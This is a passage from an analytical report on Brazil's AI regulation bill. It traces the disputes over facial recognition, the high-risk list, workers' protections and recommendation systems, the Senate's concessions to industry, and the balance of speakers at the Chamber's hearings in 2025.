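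CESeC also runs O Panóptico, a project that tracks facial recognition in policing. In December 2025 it counted 495 active projects, with 87,154,023 people potentially under surveillance. It estimated that the 600 million reais Bahia had spent since 2019 could have paid for 1,500 ambulances, 300 emergency care units and 32 years of a major hospital's costs. This comparison does not measure any effect on crime. CGI.br answers that the government has to prove that the results justify the money. Much of the groups' Brazilian evidence comes from a single research centre. Independent tests of police systems would make their case considerably stronger.

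### The case for the exceptions

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, considers even the Senate text "too restrictive". According to Transparência Brasil, he said in late 2025 that limits on facial recognition would harm essential sectors such as public security. The exceptions to these limits suggest a further argument for the technology, that a camera network can search more places than officers can when police are looking for missing people, fugitives or suspects who threaten someone's life.

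The Chamber has also backed a more permissive approach in a separate bill, PL 1828/23, by the deputy Rodrigo Gambale. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial*, published in July 2026, the version before deputies allowed facial recognition in stations, train carriages, streets and public buildings. It banned mass surveillance and required transparency and data security. A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, a time limit and an auditable record. The Senate received the bill from the Chamber on 1 September, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026).

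The rules for missing people partly address the groups' concerns, but the general permission does not, because by their reasoning a facial recognition camera in a busy street is mass surveillance whatever the law calls it. If Congress passed both bills, someone would have to decide whether the ban or the permission applied to an ordinary street camera.

In reply to Ribeiro, the December statement said that the Senate's exceptions already cover every current use in Brazilian policing. It argued that scanning everyone treats the whole population as suspects, contrary to the presumption of innocence, and that the data protection law requires specific legislation before the state processes personal data for public security. It also warned that the state might have to compensate people whom police wrongly arrest. But it asked Ribeiro only for "control mechanisms and limitations", less than the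 complete ban demanded in the August paper. CGI.br takes a middle position. It would delete the four exceptions but let regulators create new ones after public consultation, under a specific law and with human review that people could contest.

### The high-risk list

Gomes's April 2024 draft replaced the list of high-risk systems with criteria for regulators to apply later. The joint submission objected that people needed protection in health, education and work from the start. It cited an automated formula that calculated kidney function differently for Black patients and kept them at the bottom of transplant lists for years. The signatories asked senators to restore ten of the original fourteen entries. They thought the other four, on biometrics and policing, belonged among the banned uses. Article 14 of the Senate text again lists high-risk systems, but it omits credit scoring, which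 was one of the ten.

In its August 2025 paper, the Coalition asked the Chamber to keep the high-risk list open to additions and to put back credit scoring and the large-scale recommendation systems of internet platforms, which the Senate had removed. It also wanted police who search large datasets for behavioural patterns to anonymise the data first if possible and to respect the data protection law's principles of purpose and necessity.

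Its other request is to delete the Senate text's exclusion of systems that help courts with administrative acts. The 2023 bill covered the administration of justice without conditions, but the Senate text covers systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law only when they threaten individual liberties and the democratic rule of law. The Coalition wants the exclusion deleted because administrative systems can also affect access to justice. For instance, software that decides the order in which a court hears cases could delay an urgent claim for months, yet a court could classify it as administrative. The Coalition's explanation does not object to the condition about liberties, although a supplier could also use it to keep a system off the high-risk list.

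Article 14 also qualifies the whole list. It calls for considering the probability and severity of harm, and the version that CGI.br reproduces ends by exempting AI that does not influence a decision or performs only a narrow procedural task. Some exemption of this kind makes sense, because without one a spelling checker in a welfare office might count as high-risk. But it is dangerous when the assessment is optional, because a company could decide that its system was exempt without recording why.

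Some senators wanted to narrow the list further. In an amendment published by the Senado Federal, Vanderlan Cardoso proposed excluding technologies not fully identifiable as AI, to avoid unnecessary regulatory costs. The bill already applies only to AI systems, so the amendment would mostly have given companies another point to dispute.

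## Concessions in the Senate text and the effort to reverse them in the Chamber

The high-risk list still included recommendation systems when Gomes read a new version of the bill to the CTIA on 28 November 2024. They were gone by the time the committee voted a week later, and the Coalition wants them back on the list. Other protections disappeared or became weaker between the 4 July version and the Senate's vote on 10 December.

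The committee's chair, Senator Carlos Viana, had postponed the vote planned for July, and by late November senators and ministries were negotiating a new text. Valente and Martins wrote in Brasil de Fato that the federal government had quietly backed the bill, then pressed to weaken it once its economic and industry ministries joined the talks. According to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 23ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), Viana and Gomes agreed to accept further amendments to the 28 November version until 2 December. Senators filed almost fifty amendments.

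### Workers' protections

Article 56 of the July version listed protections for workers. The first, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede summarised it in its leaflet, called for rules "to mitigate" mass job displacement. The last required "human review" of automated decisions that affected workers, federal labour prosecutor Renan Kalil told a Senate human rights hearing on 3 December (transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). By then the list, now in article 58, had shrunk to three items and no longer required human review. The new article offered guidelines for public policy, such as support for "training programmes".

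Kalil was thinking of drivers and couriers who work through apps. If an app blocked a courier's account, the July version would have let the courier insist that a person review the decision. Article 58 gives the courier nothing to invoke against the company. The courier could still use the bill's general right to human review, but would first have to establish that the system counted as high-risk. Kalil said that workers in this position often have to go to court just to learn why they lost their income.

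According to Valente and Martins, CNI had wanted the worker protections removed. Some senators tried to restore them. On 28 November, Gomes listed five amendments on the subject as partly accepted, but on 5 December he rejected them, along with three newer ones. The training guideline came from an amendment by Senator Fabiano Contarato, which Gomes accepted in part. Gomes told the committee on 5 December that the article offered minimum guarantees and left the executive to develop the policy (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024).

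Kalil's evidence supports collective bargaining, a somewhat different remedy from the one the Senate removed. He cited research on German factories in the 1990s, where companies retrained workers whose tasks had passed to robots and moved them to more complex jobs. This happened more often where more workers belonged to unions. He also described how Swedish unions negotiated pay and retraining instead of resisting automation. The case for individual human review rests on the courier's problem, which bargaining may not solve if she has no union.

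### Recommendation systems and information integrity

Article 14(VIII) of the 28 November version classed as high-risk the algorithms that internet platforms use to select content and hold people's attention. Gomes deleted this provision, accepting amendments by Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas and part of one by Marcos Rogério. Valente and Martins had reported that digital platforms and supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro were targeting the bill's duties for social networks.

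Gomes told the committee that the item was too generic and that its imprecision could harm freedom of expression. He also rejected a narrower amendment covering large-scale distribution of content by services open to minors, arguing that article 13 already protected minors by banning systems meant to produce sexual abuse material. This argument is weak because a feed can harm a child without showing such material.

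Rogério's amendment also removed a criterion from article 15 that would have let regulators classify a system as high-risk for endangering information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. Gomes deleted article 31, which linked generative AI to similar concerns. He also accepted another Rogério amendment that added article 77, a clause against interpretations that restrict free expression.

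CGI.br reads article 77 as leaving systems that moderate online content to a separate law, and has asked the Chamber to delete the article. In its view, a bill founded on protecting rights contradicts itself if it stops regulators from acting on AI systems that harm free expression. Gomes had some cause for concern, since a regulator with power over "information integrity" might press platforms to take down lawful posts. But regulators could also have used the deleted criterion against systems that suppress lawful posts.

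The separate law may take years. At a Chamber hearing in September 2025, Alexandre Amorim, head of the state data-processing company Serpro, accepted this division of subjects but warned that delay would also create uncertainty. *Informação Técnica*, a summary by Chamber legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes, records his remarks.

### Risk and impact assessments

The July version required a preliminary risk assessment before a system went to market, according to the Coalition's leaflet. Gomes seems to have made the assessment optional in the 28 November version, judging by a complaint from André Fernandes, the director of the Coalition member IP.rec. Fernandes told Brasil de Fato before the committee voted that much had moved from "rules" to "good practices", and called the remaining controls partially sufficient.

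Gomes did not name a senator who had asked for this change, but he was more specific about the algorithmic impact assessment. He had partly accepted ten amendments by six senators, five of them by Marcos Pontes, to remove what he called excessive requirements. Senators then proposed four more amendments on the two assessments, which he rejected, saying he had already relaxed the rules considerably.

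The 28 November version also allowed more kinds of projects to qualify for simplified obligations, including innovation in industry and projects "of public interest". Valente and Martins feared that such gaps would leave many systems outside the bill's main duties.

Gomes rejected some of what business wanted. He kept the high-risk list open to additions and refused to give employers' confederations seats in the SIA. He also rejected special free-trade zones for AI data centres, which he thought might hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

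### Why the critics still wanted a vote

Data Privacy Brasil endorsed the 28 November version five days after Gomes read it out. Its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) acknowledged setbacks for workers, including on the constitution's promise of protection against automation, but judged that the text sought to balance innovation and fundamental rights and kept the risk-based approach.

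The organisation worried more about what senators might still remove. It warned that industry was trying to delete the copyright chapter, exempt more stages of development from impact assessment, and drop the item on recommendation systems. The copyright chapter stayed in the bill with changes. Gomes rejected an amendment to widen the bill's exemptions, saying that the existing one for research and development was already broad. Only the item on recommendation systems was removed completely.

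Paula Guedes set out the Coalition's position at the human rights hearing on the same day. She called the 28 November version "a necessary minimum" and blamed its setbacks on lobbying by large technology companies and industry. She said each new report seemed to pay less attention to fundamental rights. But the bill still included bans on some uses, impact assessments, an enforcement system and protections for artists. She thought voluntary ethical principles had failed to contain the harm since 2019. She compared the bill to Brazil's consumer code, which had imposed duties on manufacturers after defective products exploded and injured people.

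Supporting the bill also had a tactical advantage, although Guedes did not cite it. Gomes's report recommended that the Senate declare PL 21/2020 moot, so passing the new text would dispose of the older bill that the business-led coalition preferred.

After the Senate vote, Guedes told Brasil de Fato that the approved text secured a minimum of safety and that the Chamber would have to take up further amendments and subjects. She said a law was urgent because digital artists were already losing work to AI. Her assessment had barely changed in a week, although the Senate had meanwhile removed recommendation systems and information integrity. The Coalition could accept less than its statement of 3 December suggested. Accepting less was reasonable if the alternative was no law, but it may have weakened the Coalition's bargaining position, since senators could cut further without losing its support.

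### What the votes show

Viana defended the final report as the version senators had managed to agree on, even if it was not everyone's first choice. He said he had spoken to senators one by one. Gomes thanked the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, CNI and the Coalition for their support, and said CNI had indicated that it agreed with the text. CNI had been a prominent opponent, so the concessions seem to have helped change its position.

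Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024) reported that the committee approved the bill by symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without counting individual votes. Party blocs had reached a deal beforehand, according to Brasil de Fato. On the floor, only four of the 81 senators recorded their opposition.

The votes are consistent with the claim that the changes secured a majority, but they cannot prove it, because nobody counted support for the July version or for the November version that still covered recommendation systems. The slight opposition could mean that the concessions worked, or that Gomes conceded more than he needed to for a majority.

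The defenders' better argument is that an opponent can delay a bill without having the votes to defeat it. Rogério had asked in July to postpone the debate and the vote. In December Gomes accepted several of Rogério's amendments, and the bill passed within days. This makes a bargain plausible, although it would explain the changes on online speech better than those on workers.

### A second campaign in the Chamber

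Gomes described the committee's vote as a first step, because the bill would go to the Chamber and then return to the Senate. The groups could ask deputies to restore what senators had removed, but they would then have to persuade the Senate to accept those changes.

The Chamber's special committee, with 33 full members, began work on 20 May 2025 under Luísa Canziani. In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA, contribuições sobre o rol de direitos* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked members, their aides and their chiefs of staff for meetings to discuss the bill's wording and its passage through the Chamber. Private meetings mattered more than usual in August, because civil society speakers appeared at only one of the committee's four hearings that month.

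In its September 2025 submission, Data Privacy Brasil sought to restore what the Senate had cut, but some of its proposals went further than the Senate had been willing to go. Gomes had left rules on "interactive AI" for later study, after an amendment by Senator Nelsinho Trad, and had added a clause requiring periodic reviews of the law. Data Privacy Brasil took up interactive AI by proposing a right against manipulation. It also argued that a fixed assessment method would make compliance easier, which might persuade deputies who were unmoved by appeals to rights.

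Renan Gaya, a director in the federal digital-government secretariat, sided with the groups on the preliminary risk assessment. At the hearing of 16 September, he proposed making it compulsory again and giving the regulator two years to design a simplified method. But reopening the Senate's compromise also gave others a chance to seek further concessions. Gaya himself wanted to limit human review in public services to fully automated decisions, and at the same hearing the telecommunications association Conexis asked for its whole sector to be exempt from the law.

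### Who spoke at the hearings

Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), researchers at Data Privacy Brasil, measured how much attention the Chamber gave each sector. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* covers the committee's meetings from 20 May to 30 September. The researchers summarised the speeches in spreadsheets, checked their data against official minutes for meetings from July onwards, and assigned each invited speaker to one of four sectors. They classified eleven hearings, excluding the first meeting because it dealt only with the committee's work plan.

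| Hearing in 2025 | Subject | Government | Private sector | Civil society | Technical and scientific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Concepts and regulatory models | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| 17 June | Concepts and regulatory models | 29% | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| 8 July | Fundamental rights | 14% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 6 August | Governance | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| 12 August | National competitiveness | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
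| 19 August | Infrastructure and regulatory testing | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 26 August | Infrastructure and regulatory testing | 17% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 September | Generative AI and copyright | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 9 September | Generative AI and copyright | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 16 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | 50% | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| 30 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | 43% | 29% | 0% | 29% |

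Rodrigues and colleagues put the private sector's overall share of participation at 33.1%, government's at 27.7%, civil society's at 21.6% and the technical and scientific community's at 15%. These figures add up to 97.4%. The first three match simple averages of the percentages for each hearing. The same calculation gives the technical and scientific community 17.6%, which would bring the total to 100%, so the published 15% looks like a mistake. This method also gives a hearing with five speakers as much weight as one with eight.

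Without the two hearings on copyright, civil society's average share of speakers falls to about 13%. The study did not examine whether the bodies it classed as civil society were independent of corporate interests, and it acknowledged that some speakers belonged to more than one sector. It also left out the regional seminars that began on 10 October. Canziani said these would present successful uses of AI, which suggests a different balance of speakers. The study stated that it did not express the institutional position of Data Privacy Brasil, which employed the researchers and was campaigning on the bill.

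On 10 December 2025, a year after the Senate vote, 49 signatories complained publicly about the imbalance in Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025), which the Coalition had organised. They told deputies that opportunities for civil society to be heard had been "extremely limited" and asked for equal or at least balanced numbers from each sector. The signatories included journalists' organisations, dubbing artists and a street vendors' movement, as well as digital-rights groups.

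The letter's signatories wrote that only one speaker from a civil society organisation took part in the 10 June hearing, but the study's percentages for that day imply at least two, so someone must be classified differently in the two documents. The signatories also wrote that the hearing included only one woman and no Black or Indigenous speakers, but the study did not measure this kind of representation.

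### Waiting for the Chamber's text

The letter's main request was for Ribeiro to publish his report and leave time for analysis before a vote. CGI.br made a similar request in a public note and again in its 2026 technical note. It asked the Chamber to ensure "adequate time" between the presentation of Ribeiro's substitute text in committee and the final floor vote, but did not specify a number of days. Business and government are also represented on CGI.br, so the request is hard to dismiss as a campaigner's delaying tactic. The interval also mattered because Gomes had made important changes in the Senate in the last week before the committee vote.

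The Chamber has postponed the decision several times. On 9 June 2026, its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By 16 July, Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

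The bill was still before the Chamber on 1 October. By early December no vote had been reported, and Ribeiro appeared not to have published a substitute text. The groups have therefore had only his public remarks to assess, such as those on facial recognition. Ribeiro could still publish his text shortly before a vote, without giving the groups the time they requested.
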